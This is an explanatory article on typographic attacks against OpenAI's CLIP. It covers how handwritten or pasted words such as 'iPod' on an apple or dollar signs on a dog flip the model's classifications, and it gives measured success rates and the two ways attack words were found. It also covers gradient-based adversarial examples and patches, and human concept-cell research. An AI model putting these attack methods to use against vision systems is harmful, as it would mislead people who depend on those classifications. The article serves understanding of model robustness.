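# Typographic attacks on CLIP: their discovery in 2021 and the multimodal neuron explanation

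## How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. OpenAI released it in January 2021. People use it to sort photographs into categories they describe in ordinary words, and developers have built its image-processing half into later systems that answer questions about pictures. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) lists detecting hateful content, fake news and unknown objects on roads among CLIP's uses.

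A typographic attack changes a model's classification of an image by adding readable text to the scene or the picture. In the best-known case, CLIP classifies an apple as an iPod when someone sticks a handwritten note saying "iPod" on it. Goh, Olah and colleagues reported these attacks in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) and attributed them to units that respond to one concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. Both the attack and this explanation depend on what CLIP computes when it classifies an image.

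### Two encoders and one space

CLIP has two halves. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers or more. The text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Because the lengths match, one can compare a picture with a sentence directly, by taking the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(I, T) = (I · T) / (|I| |T|)

A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they stand at right angles.

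Training makes the comparison meaningful. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. Nobody labelled the images for the purpose, so CLIP learned only from the text that came with them.

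The training task is a matching game. Take a batch of N images and their N captions. There are N × N ways to pair an image with a caption, and N of them are right. Training adjusts both encoders so that the cosines of the right pairs go up and those of the other N² − N pairs go down. For image number i, the quantity to minimise is

−log [ exp(s · cos(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)) ]

where j runs over all the captions in the batch and s is a scaling factor that the network also learns. A mirror-image term asks each caption to find its picture, and the full loss averages the two. The batches were very large: according to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the blog post that announced the model, each image had to find its own text among 32,768 candidates. That makes about a billion wrong pairings per batch.

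Radford and colleagues first tried a network that predicts the caption word by word, but it learned too slowly. A simpler network that predicted only which words occur in the caption, in no particular order, learned to recognise objects three times faster. Switching from predicting captions to matching them with images made learning another four times faster. CLIP therefore only scores text that somebody supplies and never produces words itself. When it reads a sign in a photograph, the only evidence of this is a change in the numbers that the image encoder computes.

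Radford and colleagues built image encoders of two designs, five ResNets and three vision transformers. A ResNet is a convolutional network. It slides small filters across the picture, then slides more filters across the result, through dozens of layers. This produces a stack of coarse maps, which a last layer pools into one vector. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and gives each patch its own position in a sequence. Its layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions. An extra position, the class token, collects information from all the patches and yields the image vector. Goh and colleagues studied ResNets, chiefly a mid-sized one called RN50x4, while much of the later work concerns vision transformers, and findings about the insides of one design may not hold for the other.

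### From similarities to percentages

To classify an image with CLIP, one needs a list of candidate classes and nothing else. The procedure has four steps.

1. Encode the image.
2. Write a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and encode each sentence.
3. Take the cosine similarity between the image vector and each sentence vector.
4. Multiply the similarities by about 100 and apply the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1.

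In symbols, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(100 · cos(I, Tₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(100 · cos(I, Tⱼ))

and the class with the highest probability is the answer. This is the training task over again, with class descriptions in the place of captions. The procedure goes by the name of zero-shot classification, because the user supplies no example images of the classes. It works well. On ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, zero-shot CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a network that had learned from ImageNet's own 1.28 million labelled photographs.

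Multiplying by 100 strongly affects the probabilities. The factor is the s in the training loss, which Radford and colleagues let the network learn but capped at 100. Suppose there are only two classes, apple and iPod, and we photograph an apple before and after attaching a label. The similarities in this table are invented for illustration, and the probabilities are calculated from them.

| Class description | Similarity without label | Probability | Similarity with label | Probability |
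|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of an apple" | 0.26 | 99.3% | 0.24 | 0.7% |
| "a photo of an iPod" | 0.21 | 0.7% | 0.29 | 99.3% |

Without the label, the photograph's similarity to "apple" is 0.05 higher than its similarity to "iPod". CLIP multiplies this difference by 100 to get 5, and e⁵ is about 148, so the odds are about 148 to 1 in favor of apple. The label lowers the apple similarity by 0.02 and raises the iPod similarity by 0.08, on a scale from −1 to 1, which changes the odds to about 148 to 1 in favor of iPod. Without the factor of 100, CLIP would have assigned the unlabeled photograph probabilities of 51% for apple and 49% for iPod.

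Gaps of this size are realistic. The example in OpenAI's *CLIP* repository on GitHub compares a picture of a diagram with "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and prints 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. These percentages imply that the similarity to "a diagram" exceeds the similarity to "a dog" by only about 0.055. A figure of 99% from CLIP therefore means that one description fits somewhat better than the others it was compared with. That description may still fit loosely, and a small change in the similarities could be enough to displace it. The attacking text can do this without hiding the apple from the model. In the invented example, the apple similarity barely changes, while the other similarity rises. Wang and colleagues likewise describe the effect as a push on the image's vector in the direction of the added text's meaning.

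The percentages also depend on the list. Softmax divides 100% among the candidates, with no "none of these" option unless someone adds one. Adding 998 classes, each with a similarity of 0.20, to the list for the unlabelled apple leaves "apple" in first place but reduces its percentage from 99.3% to about 29%, even though its similarity to the photograph stays the same. OpenAI researchers also gave CLIP photographs of faces and a list that mixed racial categories with terms such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP put about 32.3% of the images of people aged 0 to 20 under the offensive terms. When the researchers added "child" to the list, the share fell to about 8.7%.

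The most important list of classes for typographic attacks is ImageNet's. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* gives 1,000 classes for the usual version, ranging from tench and goldfish through 100-odd breeds of dog to household objects. They include "iPod" and "piggy bank". A classifier with this list can answer "iPod" when shown a photograph of an apple with a note on it, but it cannot answer "an apple with a note on it". The list partly explains why the famous error looks so absurd, but it cannot alone explain why "iPod" scored higher than every fruit on the list.

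### Linear probes and neurons

There is a second way to get a classifier out of CLIP, and it leaves the text encoder out altogether. One runs a set of labelled images through the image encoder, records the numbers that come out, and fits a simple classifier to them. This is a linear probe. It scores each class by a weighted sum:

scoreₖ = bₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼ aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the model's jth internal number for the image, wₖⱼ is the weight on that number for class k, and bₖ is a constant for class k. Fitting the probe changes only the weights and constants, not CLIP itself.

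Zero-shot classification has nearly the same form as the linear probe, since the cosine of two vectors of length 1 is also a weighted sum of the image vector's entries. The weights come from the text encoder in zero-shot classification and from labelled examples in the probe. If a written word misleads both classifiers, the trouble cannot lie only in the text encoder or in the wording of "a photo of a", so the word must have changed what the image encoder computes. The probe's weakness is that it may rely on quirks of the images it was trained on. OpenAI found that a linear classifier raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by almost 10% over the zero-shot method, but did no better on average across seven other datasets that test robustness.

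A researcher can also attach a probe to a layer inside the image encoder to read the activations of its neurons. An artificial neuron is a unit of a layer that computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, usually followed by a simple step such as replacing negative values with zero. The result is its activation. In a convolutional layer, each neuron has an activation at every position of a coarse grid over the image, and researchers can average these to get a single number for the whole image. Goh and colleagues give activations in standard deviations, so "30" means thirty times the neuron's typical spread over a large set of images.

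Researchers have to infer what a neuron responds to, most simply by running many images through the model and looking at those that activate the neuron most strongly. A probe then relates the neuron to a classification decision. If the neuron's weight for a class is large and positive, whatever activates the neuron also raises the score of that class. An ordinary probe is hard to interpret because it gives some small weight to each of the thousands of neurons in a layer. OpenAI therefore used a sparse probe in its study of neurons. The fitting procedure for a sparse probe penalises weights and drives most of them to zero, leaving a short list of neurons for each class.

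### Fooling a classifier before 2021

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues described what are now called adversarial examples, images that someone has deliberately altered so that a network misclassifies them, though a person hardly notices the change. Within about a week of CLIP's release, Fort showed how to make them for CLIP in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*.

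The method works on almost any neural network. The attacker chooses a wrong answer, such as "frog" for a picture of an airplane, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows what small change to each pixel would make "frog" more probable. The attacker then changes all the pixels a little in that direction and repeats the process. Fort typically needed fewer than 100 such steps to bring the wrong class above 90%, on a ten-class test where CLIP's accuracy on unaltered images was 87.37%.

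Fort then replaced the class names with other words and descriptions. CLIP also classified the airplane altered towards "frog" as a "toad", although that word had not been used to alter the image. It matched another airplane, altered towards "deer", to "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". Such indirect descriptions matched less reliably, but the results suggest that the changed pixels had moved the image vector towards the general idea of the target, not just towards one label.

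Such an attack needs control over individual pixels and either the model's weights or some way to estimate the gradient. "Adversarial Patch", a 2017 paper by Brown and colleagues, introduced an attack that doesn't need control over individual pixels. It uses the same kind of optimisation but changes only a small region of the image, with no limit on how visible the change is. The pattern is tuned over many backgrounds and positions so that it still works when printed and photographed. When the printed sticker is placed next to a banana, the classifier labels the image "toaster". People can easily see the patch, but it looks like a psychedelic blob with no obvious meaning, and somebody still has to compute it. OpenAI contrasted such patches with typographic attacks, which also work on physical objects in front of a camera but require no more technology than pen and paper.

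### What CLIP could already read

An attack with pen and paper requires a model that can read, and OpenAI's blog post described learning to read as behaviour "that does not occur in standard ImageNet models". Radford and colleagues measured CLIP's reading ability on five datasets. Reading the text helps a model reach the right answer in all five, so the tests could show that CLIP reads, but not what it does when a word and an object disagree.

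Zero-shot CLIP did badly on handwritten digits, with 88% accuracy compared with 99.75% for people. A basic statistical classifier that works on the raw pixels does better than CLIP. CLIP's accuracy was 51% on house numbers photographed from the street. It was much better with words, reaching about 90% on cropped photographs of single words.

The two remaining tests required more than recognising characters. One was detecting hateful memes, where the offence often lies in the combination of caption and picture. CLIP received only the pixels but was competitive with specialised systems that received the caption as typed text. In the other, Radford and colleagues rendered sentences from film reviews as images and fitted a linear probe to tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones. The probe was right 80.5% of the time, compared with 80% for a simple language model with direct access to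 the words. Good language models of the time scored far higher. But a linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the image encoder's features, so it could not have derived the sentence's meaning from the shapes of the letters. The encoder must already have turned those shapes into features that track what the sentence means.

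## Concept cells in the human brain, from 2005 onwards

Goh and colleagues compared the units they found in CLIP with neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of the brain that contains the hippocampus and the amygdala. Some neurons there, which neuroscientists call concept cells, fire both when a patient sees a photograph of a certain actress and when the patient reads her name. The idea that such cells exist predates the evidence for them, and one of the names for it comes from a joke.

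In 1969 the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT about a fictional neurosurgeon who treats a man with a difficult mother by erasing her from his brain. In the version retold in Quanta Magazine's *Concept cells help your brain abstract information and build memories* (2025), the surgeon then moves on to "grandmother cells". The term came to mean a single neuron dedicated to each familiar person, although Lettvin's surgeon had to remove several thousand neurons to erase the mother. At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed that cells high in the visual hierarchy represent whole objects, and called them "gnostic" cells. According to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, both ideas were hard to test until researchers could record from single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe.

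### Eight patients and 993 units

Epilepsy surgery made such recordings possible. When drugs fail to control a patient's seizures, surgeons may remove the tissue in which the seizures start. If other tests can't pinpoint that tissue, they implant electrodes deep in the brain and wait a week or so for seizures to occur. Fine wires at the tip of each electrode pick up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of nearby neurons. Software sorts the spikes by shape into "units". A single unit is probably one neuron, while a multi-unit pools several neurons that the software could not separate.

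Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight such patients in 21 sessions. Earlier recordings had included some oddly selective units, such as one that responded only to three quite different pictures of Bill Clinton and another that responded only to the Beatles. To study such units systematically, the researchers had to find out within hours which people or things the few neurons near their wires responded to.

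In a screening session, usually early in the morning, the researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, buildings, animals and objects. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to report whether it contained a face. The researchers quickly picked out the pictures that had made at least one unit respond. In a testing session of about half an hour, they then showed three to eight views of each person or thing in those pictures. In 18 of the 21 sessions, they also showed written names.

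Each picture was shown six times, and a unit's response to it was the median number of spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared. A unit counted as responsive if its response to at least one picture was two or more spikes and was more than five standard deviations above the unit's average baseline. Of 993 units, 132 met both criteria. On average, these responded to 2.8% of the pictures, or two or three out of almost 90.

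Those two or three pictures might have nothing in common, so the researchers next tested whether they showed the same person. For any threshold number of spikes, the hit rate is the share of the person's pictures that exceed it, and the false positive rate is the share of all other pictures that do. Plotting the hit rate against the false positive rate as the threshold is lowered gives an ROC curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a random picture of the person draws more spikes than a random other picture, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a unit that detects the person perfectly and about 0.5 for a unit whose response doesn't depend on who is in the picture. The researchers computed the same area for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures, and called a unit invariant only if the area for the person's pictures was larger than all 99.

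By this test, 51 of the 132 responsive units were invariant. Of these, 38 preferred a person, six a landmark, five an animal and two a kind of food. Their areas ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94. An invariant unit therefore responds mainly to different pictures of one thing, though it may miss some of those pictures or respond to a few others. Eight of the 51 responded to two different individuals or to an individual and an object.

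The most famous unit was in the left posterior hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures. It fired to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, averaging nearly five spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and was almost silent otherwise. Its area under the ROC curve was a perfect 1.00. But it did not respond to photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, which the researchers counted as "other" pictures. The score would have been lower if they had counted those as pictures of Aniston.

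A unit in another patient's right anterior hippocampus is better evidence of an abstract representation. It responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, but not to other pictures of Catwoman. It also responded to the written name "Halle Berry", which looks nothing like a face.

In the third example, a multi-unit in the left anterior hippocampus responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House and of the Baha'i Temple, and the patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house. The firing may have followed what the patient believed. It may also have followed the buildings' shape, since buildings that a person confuses presumably look alike, and a multi-unit can mix neurons that respond to different things. But shape cannot explain why the same multi-unit responded to the words "Sydney Opera" and not to "Eiffel Tower".

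Only eight of the 132 responsive units, about 6%, responded to both an individual and that person's written name, but not to other names. Six of the eight were in the hippocampus. Three sessions did not include names, which lowers the count a little, but the Halle Berry unit was clearly not typical of the cells in this experiment. Quian Quiroga and colleagues suggested that such responses come from repeatedly encountering the same individual in different pictures and words.

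### Spoken names and new acquaintances

The same group studied responses to names further in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). This time, patients saw three pictures of each person or object, saw the written name and heard the name in a computer-generated voice. A neuron in one patient's hippocampus responded to Oprah Winfrey in all these forms and, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another neuron, in the entorhinal cortex next to the hippocampus, responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name. Responses that held across pictures, text and sound became more common at each successive stage of the medial temporal lobe.

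Such cells can develop their responses quickly. National Geographic's *The Legend of Grandmother Cells Continues* describes neurons that responded to the sight and name of individual researchers whom the patients had met only a day or two earlier. A later study, *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, reports a neuron in the amygdala that responded to a picture of a banana, the written word and the smell.

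Quian Quiroga told ABC News in 2009 that "what matters for the human is the concept, not how you trigger the concept" (*Do You Have Brain Cells Devoted to Oprah?*). But the early experiments showed each stimulus only six times, too few to reveal whether a cell responds to a name in the same way as to a face. Rey, Gori and colleagues showed each stimulus 30 times to find out, and reported the results in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (2020). They found 35 responsive units among 450 in six patients, and 47 cases in which a person triggered a response.

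Concept cells usually responded similarly to different photographs of one person, but their responses to a photograph and a written name differed more often. Rey and colleagues compared pairs of stimuli that had each triggered a response. For two photographs, the responses differed significantly in strength in 20% of pairs and in timing in 8%. For a photograph and a name, the figures were 35% and 44%, and responses to names came later. Rey and colleagues attributed the difference to the very different routes by which pictures and words reach these cells.

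### Sparse coding and grandmother cells

Each session used only a few dozen pictures, so any such cell might also respond to many things it was not tested on. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues estimated how many in their 2006 paper, *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. They defined a neuron's sparseness, a, as the fraction of all the things a person can recognise that the neuron responds to. If each neuron responded to only one thing, a would be one divided by the number of things. In a fully distributed code, it would be one half.

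Suppose a neuron responds to r out of S pictures, and that every value of a between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives a probability density for a:

f(a) = (S + 1) · C(S, r) · aʳ · (1 − a)^(S − r)

Here C(S, r) is the number of ways to choose r pictures from S. The average of this distribution is (r + 1) / (S + 2), so a neuron that responds to none of 88 pictures still has an expected sparseness of 1/90, or about 1%. If a person recognises 10,000 things, the neuron might respond to more than a hundred that were not among the 88 pictures.

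Sparseness is hard to estimate from a single neuron, so Waydo and colleagues pooled 1,425 units from 34 sessions. They concluded that the fraction of neurons activated by a typical picture most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%, with a best estimate of 0.54% under the strict criterion of five standard deviations. The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, so at 0.54% a typical picture would activate about five million of them. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 of them.

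These figures are rough. Many neurons stay silent throughout a recording, and researchers choose pictures familiar to the patient, which probably draw more responses than unfamiliar ones. Both facts suggest that the true fraction is lower. The model also assumes that all neurons are equally sparse, which fits the data only loosely. At 0.54%, it predicts about 16 responsive units in an average session. The researchers found about eight, but together these responded to nearly as many pictures as the model predicted for 16. Waydo and colleagues considered the agreement very good and pointed to the varying size of the sessions. Some neurons may also respond to many more pictures than others do. Rey and colleagues later estimated that about 0.2% of neurons fire to a familiar concept, which would still be about two million neurons.

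This arithmetic rules out the literal grandmother cell. If only one neuron in a billion represented Jennifer Aniston, electrodes that record a few dozen neurons would almost never find it. *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* describes the same problem as a hit rate that "seems too high". A 2008 review by Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues, *Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*, argues instead that each concept activates a small fraction of the neurons and that each neuron can help represent several concepts.

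A more cautious version of the theory allows many neurons per person, as long as none of them responds to anyone else. An experiment with a hundred pictures can't prove that a neuron responds to only one person, and several cells are evidence against this version. The Aniston unit also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*, and another cell responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. In the 2020 recordings, seven of the 35 responsive units had more than one preferred person.

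Some researchers still defend the grandmother cell theory. *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites the Winfrey and Hussein neurons to argue that the brain uses such cells widely. Defenders can also save the theory by widening a cell's concept, so that the Aniston unit stands for "the actresses in *Friends*", but if they can change the concept after every recording, no recording could contradict the theory.

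### Memory rather than recognition

In *Concept cells* (2012), Quian Quiroga set out the term that has since replaced "Jennifer Aniston neuron" and argued that these cells serve memory. To remember meeting a friend in a café, the brain must link the friend to the café. If a small, distinct group of neurons represents each, the brain can form the link by strengthening a few connections. Cells that respond to two related people would then be the trace of such a link, and would help explain how one thought leads to another.

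Two older observations fit this account. People who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally, so vision does not seem to depend on these cells. The cells also fire late, probably after the brain has already recognised the person. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* reports a latency of about 300 milliseconds, although cells in the parahippocampal cortex, which borders the hippocampus, respond 50 to 100 milliseconds sooner.

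More direct evidence comes from *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026), for which Niediek, Reber and colleagues recorded from 17 patients through the night, in 40 sessions. For each session, they chose up to 12 pictures that had activated neurons that morning and made a story from them. In the evening, the patients learned the story and told it from memory six times.

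Cells in the hippocampus and amygdala that preferred the next item fired more in the five seconds before its picture appeared, while the patient was trying to recall it. During deep sleep, pairs of concept cells in the hippocampus fired together more often than comparable pairs of unresponsive neurons. The order in which cells fired did not match the order of the story. So the cells appear to represent who and what was in a memory, while the order of events must be stored in some other way.

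### How many of the cells respond to a name

Niediek and colleagues also report the largest of these counts of cells that respond to both a picture and a written name. Of 1,415 units, 339 responded to at least one picture. They set aside 25 that responded to more than one, which left 314. Of these, 86 also responded to the written name, and they called only these 86 concept cells. The share ranged from 43% in the amygdala to 12% in the parahippocampal cortex, with 32% in the hippocampus.

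| Recordings | Showings per stimulus | Responses to pictures | Also to the written name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quian Quiroga and colleagues, 2005 | 6 | 132 units | 8 (6%) |
| Rey and colleagues, 2020 | 30 | 47 cases of a unit responding to a person | 38% |
| Niediek and colleagues, 2026 | 20 | 314 units with exactly one effective picture | 86 (27%) |

The rise from 6% to 27% could come from differences in method, without any change in the cells or error in the first count. More showings make a weak response to a name easier to detect, and Niediek and colleagues used a lower threshold for names than for pictures. They also had no names to show in four sessions, so 86 is if anything too low. In every count, most of the cells that respond to a picture show no detectable response to the name.

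Responding to "exactly one picture" is also a weaker condition than it sounds. The evening test contained only the pictures from the story, typically nine, with one for each concept, so it could not show whether a cell would respond to a different photograph of the same person. It also could not show much about the cell's other preferences. A neuron that responded to 2% of everything a person can recognise would respond to hundreds of things. If it responded to at least one of nine unrelated pictures, the chance that it responded to exactly one would be about 92%. Niediek and colleagues found a similar share, 314 out of 339, although their pictures were not a random selection.

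The recorded neurons are a small and uneven sample. Surgeons place the electrodes where they suspect epilepsy, and the wires miss most of the surrounding neurons. Waydo and colleagues mention that 120 to 140 neurons may lie within range of a four-wire electrode in one part of the hippocampus, but researchers usually identify between one and five units per electrode. Some of the silent neurons may respond only to very specific stimuli that were not shown. Niediek and colleagues similarly point out that any unit they recorded without a response might have qualified as a concept cell if the right concept had been presented.

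## From noticing that CLIP reads to the iPod label

Early in the project, before they tested CLIP's ability to read, Radford and colleagues noticed that it was starting to recognise text in pictures, in a primitive way, and that it kept getting better at this. A common suite of 12 datasets for comparing image models would have missed this ability because none of them depended on reading, so they also ran a broader suite of 27. Linear probes on CLIP beat the best ImageNet model on 21 of the 27. Some of the largest leads were on film-review sentences and hateful memes, where the words in the picture matter most.

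### Who found what

Goh and colleagues published their article in the online journal Distill on 4 March 2021, two months after OpenAI announced CLIP. The credits at the end list what each person did, which is enough to reconstruct most of the discovery.

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. Gabriel Goh, a co-author of the CLIP paper, led the study of the model's internals, and Shan Carter and Michael Petrov worked with him on the first investigations. Petrov built the software that finds the images in a dataset that activate each neuron most strongly. While looking through these images, Petrov and Goh found the first multimodal neuron, which responded to Spider-Man.

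Radford was advising Goh every week. After the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, Radford proposed attacks with misleading text as a promising line of research. Chelsea Voss then confirmed that these attacks worked on both the zero-shot classifier and the linear probe. Voss also suggested looking for attacks that work "in the wild", on real objects in front of a camera, and found some that fool the zero-shot classifier. Voss examined how individual neurons respond to pictures of dictionary words only after that. Nick Cammarata came up with the comparison with the human brain that frames the whole article.

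The credits give no dates, but they suggest a somewhat different account from the body of the article. In the body, Goh and colleagues first present neurons that react strongly to text, then wonder whether handwriting could fool the model, and test this as a hypothesis. In the credits, the idea comes from the person who had first noticed CLIP reading, and is prompted by the discovery that CLIP classifies images by their text. That discovery may have come from looking at neurons, or just at CLIP's answers.

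This affects how much evidence the attacks provide about the neurons. If someone had predicted the attacks from the neurons alone, their success would be decent evidence that the neurons are responsible. But anyone who knew that CLIP reads, and that it matches what it reads to descriptions, had reason enough to try a false label, even without knowing about the neurons.

On the day the article appeared, OpenAI also released the weights of two more CLIP models, including RN50x4, the main one Goh and colleagues had studied. Outsiders could now try the attacks themselves. By the end of the month, Noever and Noever (2021) had fooled CLIP with pasted words in *Reading Isn't Believing*.

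### The apple

For the physical test, the researchers stuck false labels on several common objects and checked how the classification changed. The best-known object is a Granny Smith apple, which has its own class in ImageNet. It was photographed plain and with a handwritten "iPod" label.

CLIP recognised the plain apple, but with the label attached, the zero-shot classifier identified it as an iPod. These two photographs alone don't prove that the word caused the error, because the paper also hides part of the apple and adds a pale rectangle, and either change could mislead a classifier. Vice's *Ultra Sophisticated Computer Vision Defeated by Pen and Paper* reports that the researchers tried several labels on the apple and that CLIP was misled every time. The other labels serve as controls: if the answer changes with the word, the presence of paper or handwriting alone can't explain it.

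Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident in "iPod" with the label than in the right answer without it. *Zero-Shot Image Classification with CLIP*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library AutoGluon, gives exact numbers for a later run on OpenAI's two photographs, in which CLIP chose from only six classes.

| Class name | No label | Label saying "iPod" |
|---|---|---|
| Granny Smith | 99.85% | 2.43% |
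| iPod | 0.13% | 97.56% |
| library | 0.002% | 0.0003% |
| pizza | 0.004% | 0.0001% |
| toaster | 0.007% | 0.003% |
| dough | 0.009% | 0.005% |

In the tutorial, CLIP is slightly less confident in the wrong answer than it had been in the right one, the reverse of what Gizmodo reported. With only six candidate answers, little of the probability for the unlabelled apple goes to the wrong ones. The tutorial may also use a different version of CLIP from the one in OpenAI's experiment.

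These percentages allow a rough estimate of how much the label changed the similarities. The odds were about 795 to 1 in favour of "Granny Smith" without the label and about 40 to 1 in favour of "iPod" with it. If the model multiplies its similarities by 100, as CLIP normally does, the similarity for "Granny Smith" was 0.067 higher than for "iPod" without the label (the natural logarithm of 795, divided by 100) and 0.037 lower with it. The label therefore changed the difference between the two similarities by about 0.10.

 

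Most of that shift came from a higher similarity to "iPod". Measured against "toaster", a class unrelated to either photograph, the similarity to "iPod" rose by about 0.076 and the similarity to "Granny Smith" fell by about 0.028, so the model was still detecting the apple.

"iPod" was also the second-ranked label for the photograph of the plain apple, well ahead of the foods "pizza" and "dough". Perhaps CLIP had learned to associate apples with Apple, the company that made the iPod, which would make the famous example a slightly easy case for the attack.

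### Eight copies on a thousand images

A photographed apple shows that the attack can work, but not how often. Labelling objects by hand doesn't scale, so Goh and colleagues automated the test. Their program wrote a piece of text eight times onto an ImageNet picture, always in the same style and at the same positions, which they had chosen arbitrarily.

Before the attack, CLIP gave a picture of a chihuahua 17.5% for "Chihuahua", 14.3% for "Miniature Pinscher" and 7.3% for "French Bulldog". All nine leading classes were dog breeds, so only the breed was uncertain. After the program added "pizza" eight times, CLIP gave 83.7% for "pizza" and 1.5% for "Chihuahua". For a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it, CLIP gave 95.5% for "iPod" and 0.2% for "meerkat".

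Behind "pizza" came "pretzel", with "broccoli" and "hot dog" a little further down. None of these had been among the first nine before. Merely matching the letters p-i-z-z-a to a class name would not explain the rise of "broccoli", so the word seems to have shifted the ranking towards food in general.

"Chihuahua" still ranked third out of 1,000 classes, but its probability fell by more than the higher score for "pizza" can explain. If the text had raised only that score, the probability of every other class would have fallen by the same factor, about six. The probabilities of "Chihuahua", "French Bulldog" and "Italian Greyhound" fell by factors of 12 to 15, and that of "Miniature Pinscher" by at least 47. The eight copies of the text covered parts of the dog, which may account for some of the larger drops.

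The researchers measured each attack's success rate on 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, which is reserved for testing. An attack succeeded if the target class came first, but it did not count if that class already came first without the text. They also measured how many pixels the text changed by any amount. These are the results for four attacks on the linear probe.

| Added text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
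|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

With 1,000 images, chance accounts for about three percentage points at most in either direction, so the differences between the words are too large to be chance. The amount of ink doesn't explain them either, because "meow" changed more pixels than "trash" but succeeded half as often.

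The list of classes probably explains part of the gap. ImageNet has several kinds of shark and several kinds of domestic cat. If "shark" turned a picture into a hammerhead, or "meow" turned one into a tabby, the attack had partly worked but counted as a failure. "Trash" had fewer similar classes that the probe could choose instead of the target. The probe may also have learned to use the written word from its training photographs, since real waste containers sometimes have "trash" written on them.

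Some of the successes didn't overturn a correct answer. Before the attack, the probe classified 74.2% of the images correctly and about 258 incorrectly, and an attack that replaces one wrong answer with another counts as a success. In the worst case, where all 258 of those images went over to the target class, "trash" would still have overturned 696 of the 742 correct answers, or 94%. For the dollar signs, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 106, or 14%.

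The attacks work even on a linear probe, which doesn't use the text encoder, so the image encoder must be turning the written word "trash" into some of the same internal numbers as a picture of a bin.

Goh and colleagues report a 97% success rate for their best attacks, which changed around 7% of the pixels. None of the four attacks in the table reaches 97%, so the figure must come from a different word or from the zero-shot classifier, which Voss also attacked. The zero-shot classifier is plausible, because a picture with "pizza" written on it eight times should match "a photo of a pizza" well. Since 97% is the best result of a search, we can't infer much from it about how well an arbitrary word would work.

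### Where the words came from

The researchers found their attack words in two ways, and only one of them involved neurons.

For the first method, they looked through CLIP's neurons by hand for ones that seemed sensitive to particular kinds of text. One neuron that responded to piggy banks also responded to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign. Another responded to waste containers, necklaces and the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". This method produced the attacks on "piggy bank", "waste container" and "Siamese cat". In all three, the added text differs from the name of the target class, so the attack can't work by naming the class.

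The second method was brute force. The researchers searched all of ImageNet's class names for short ones that worked as attacks by themselves, and found "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library". This search requires only the model's answers and no knowledge of its neurons.

The words chosen from the neurons' responses included the strongest attack in the table and the two weakest, with "shark" in between. Four words are too few to compare the methods properly, but they show that a neuron can respond to text that doesn't change the classification.

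OpenAI's main illustration of the neuron explanation was an attack with dollar signs, in which the text makes a "finance neuron" fire and the model then classifies a dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder notes that the dog was a poodle, with several dollar signs over the picture. According to Vice, the same thing happened to a chainsaw, horse chestnuts and a vaulted ceiling. Yet on the linear probe, the attack succeeded on only 36.4% of images. At that rate, four images picked at random would all be classified as piggy banks less than 2% of the time. Either OpenAI chose pictures on which the attack worked, which is normal for illustrations, or the pictures come from the zero-shot classifier and the attack works better there.

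### Compared with stickers and with people

Goh and colleagues considered their success rates competitive with those of the adversarial patch, a computed sticker that makes a classifier label a banana as a toaster, but noted that the patch had attacked a different model. The attacks also differ in other ways. The patch is a single sticker, whereas the automated text attack placed eight copies of the text across the picture. An attacker can compute a patch for any class but has to find text that works, and dollar signs mostly failed to produce the label "piggy bank".

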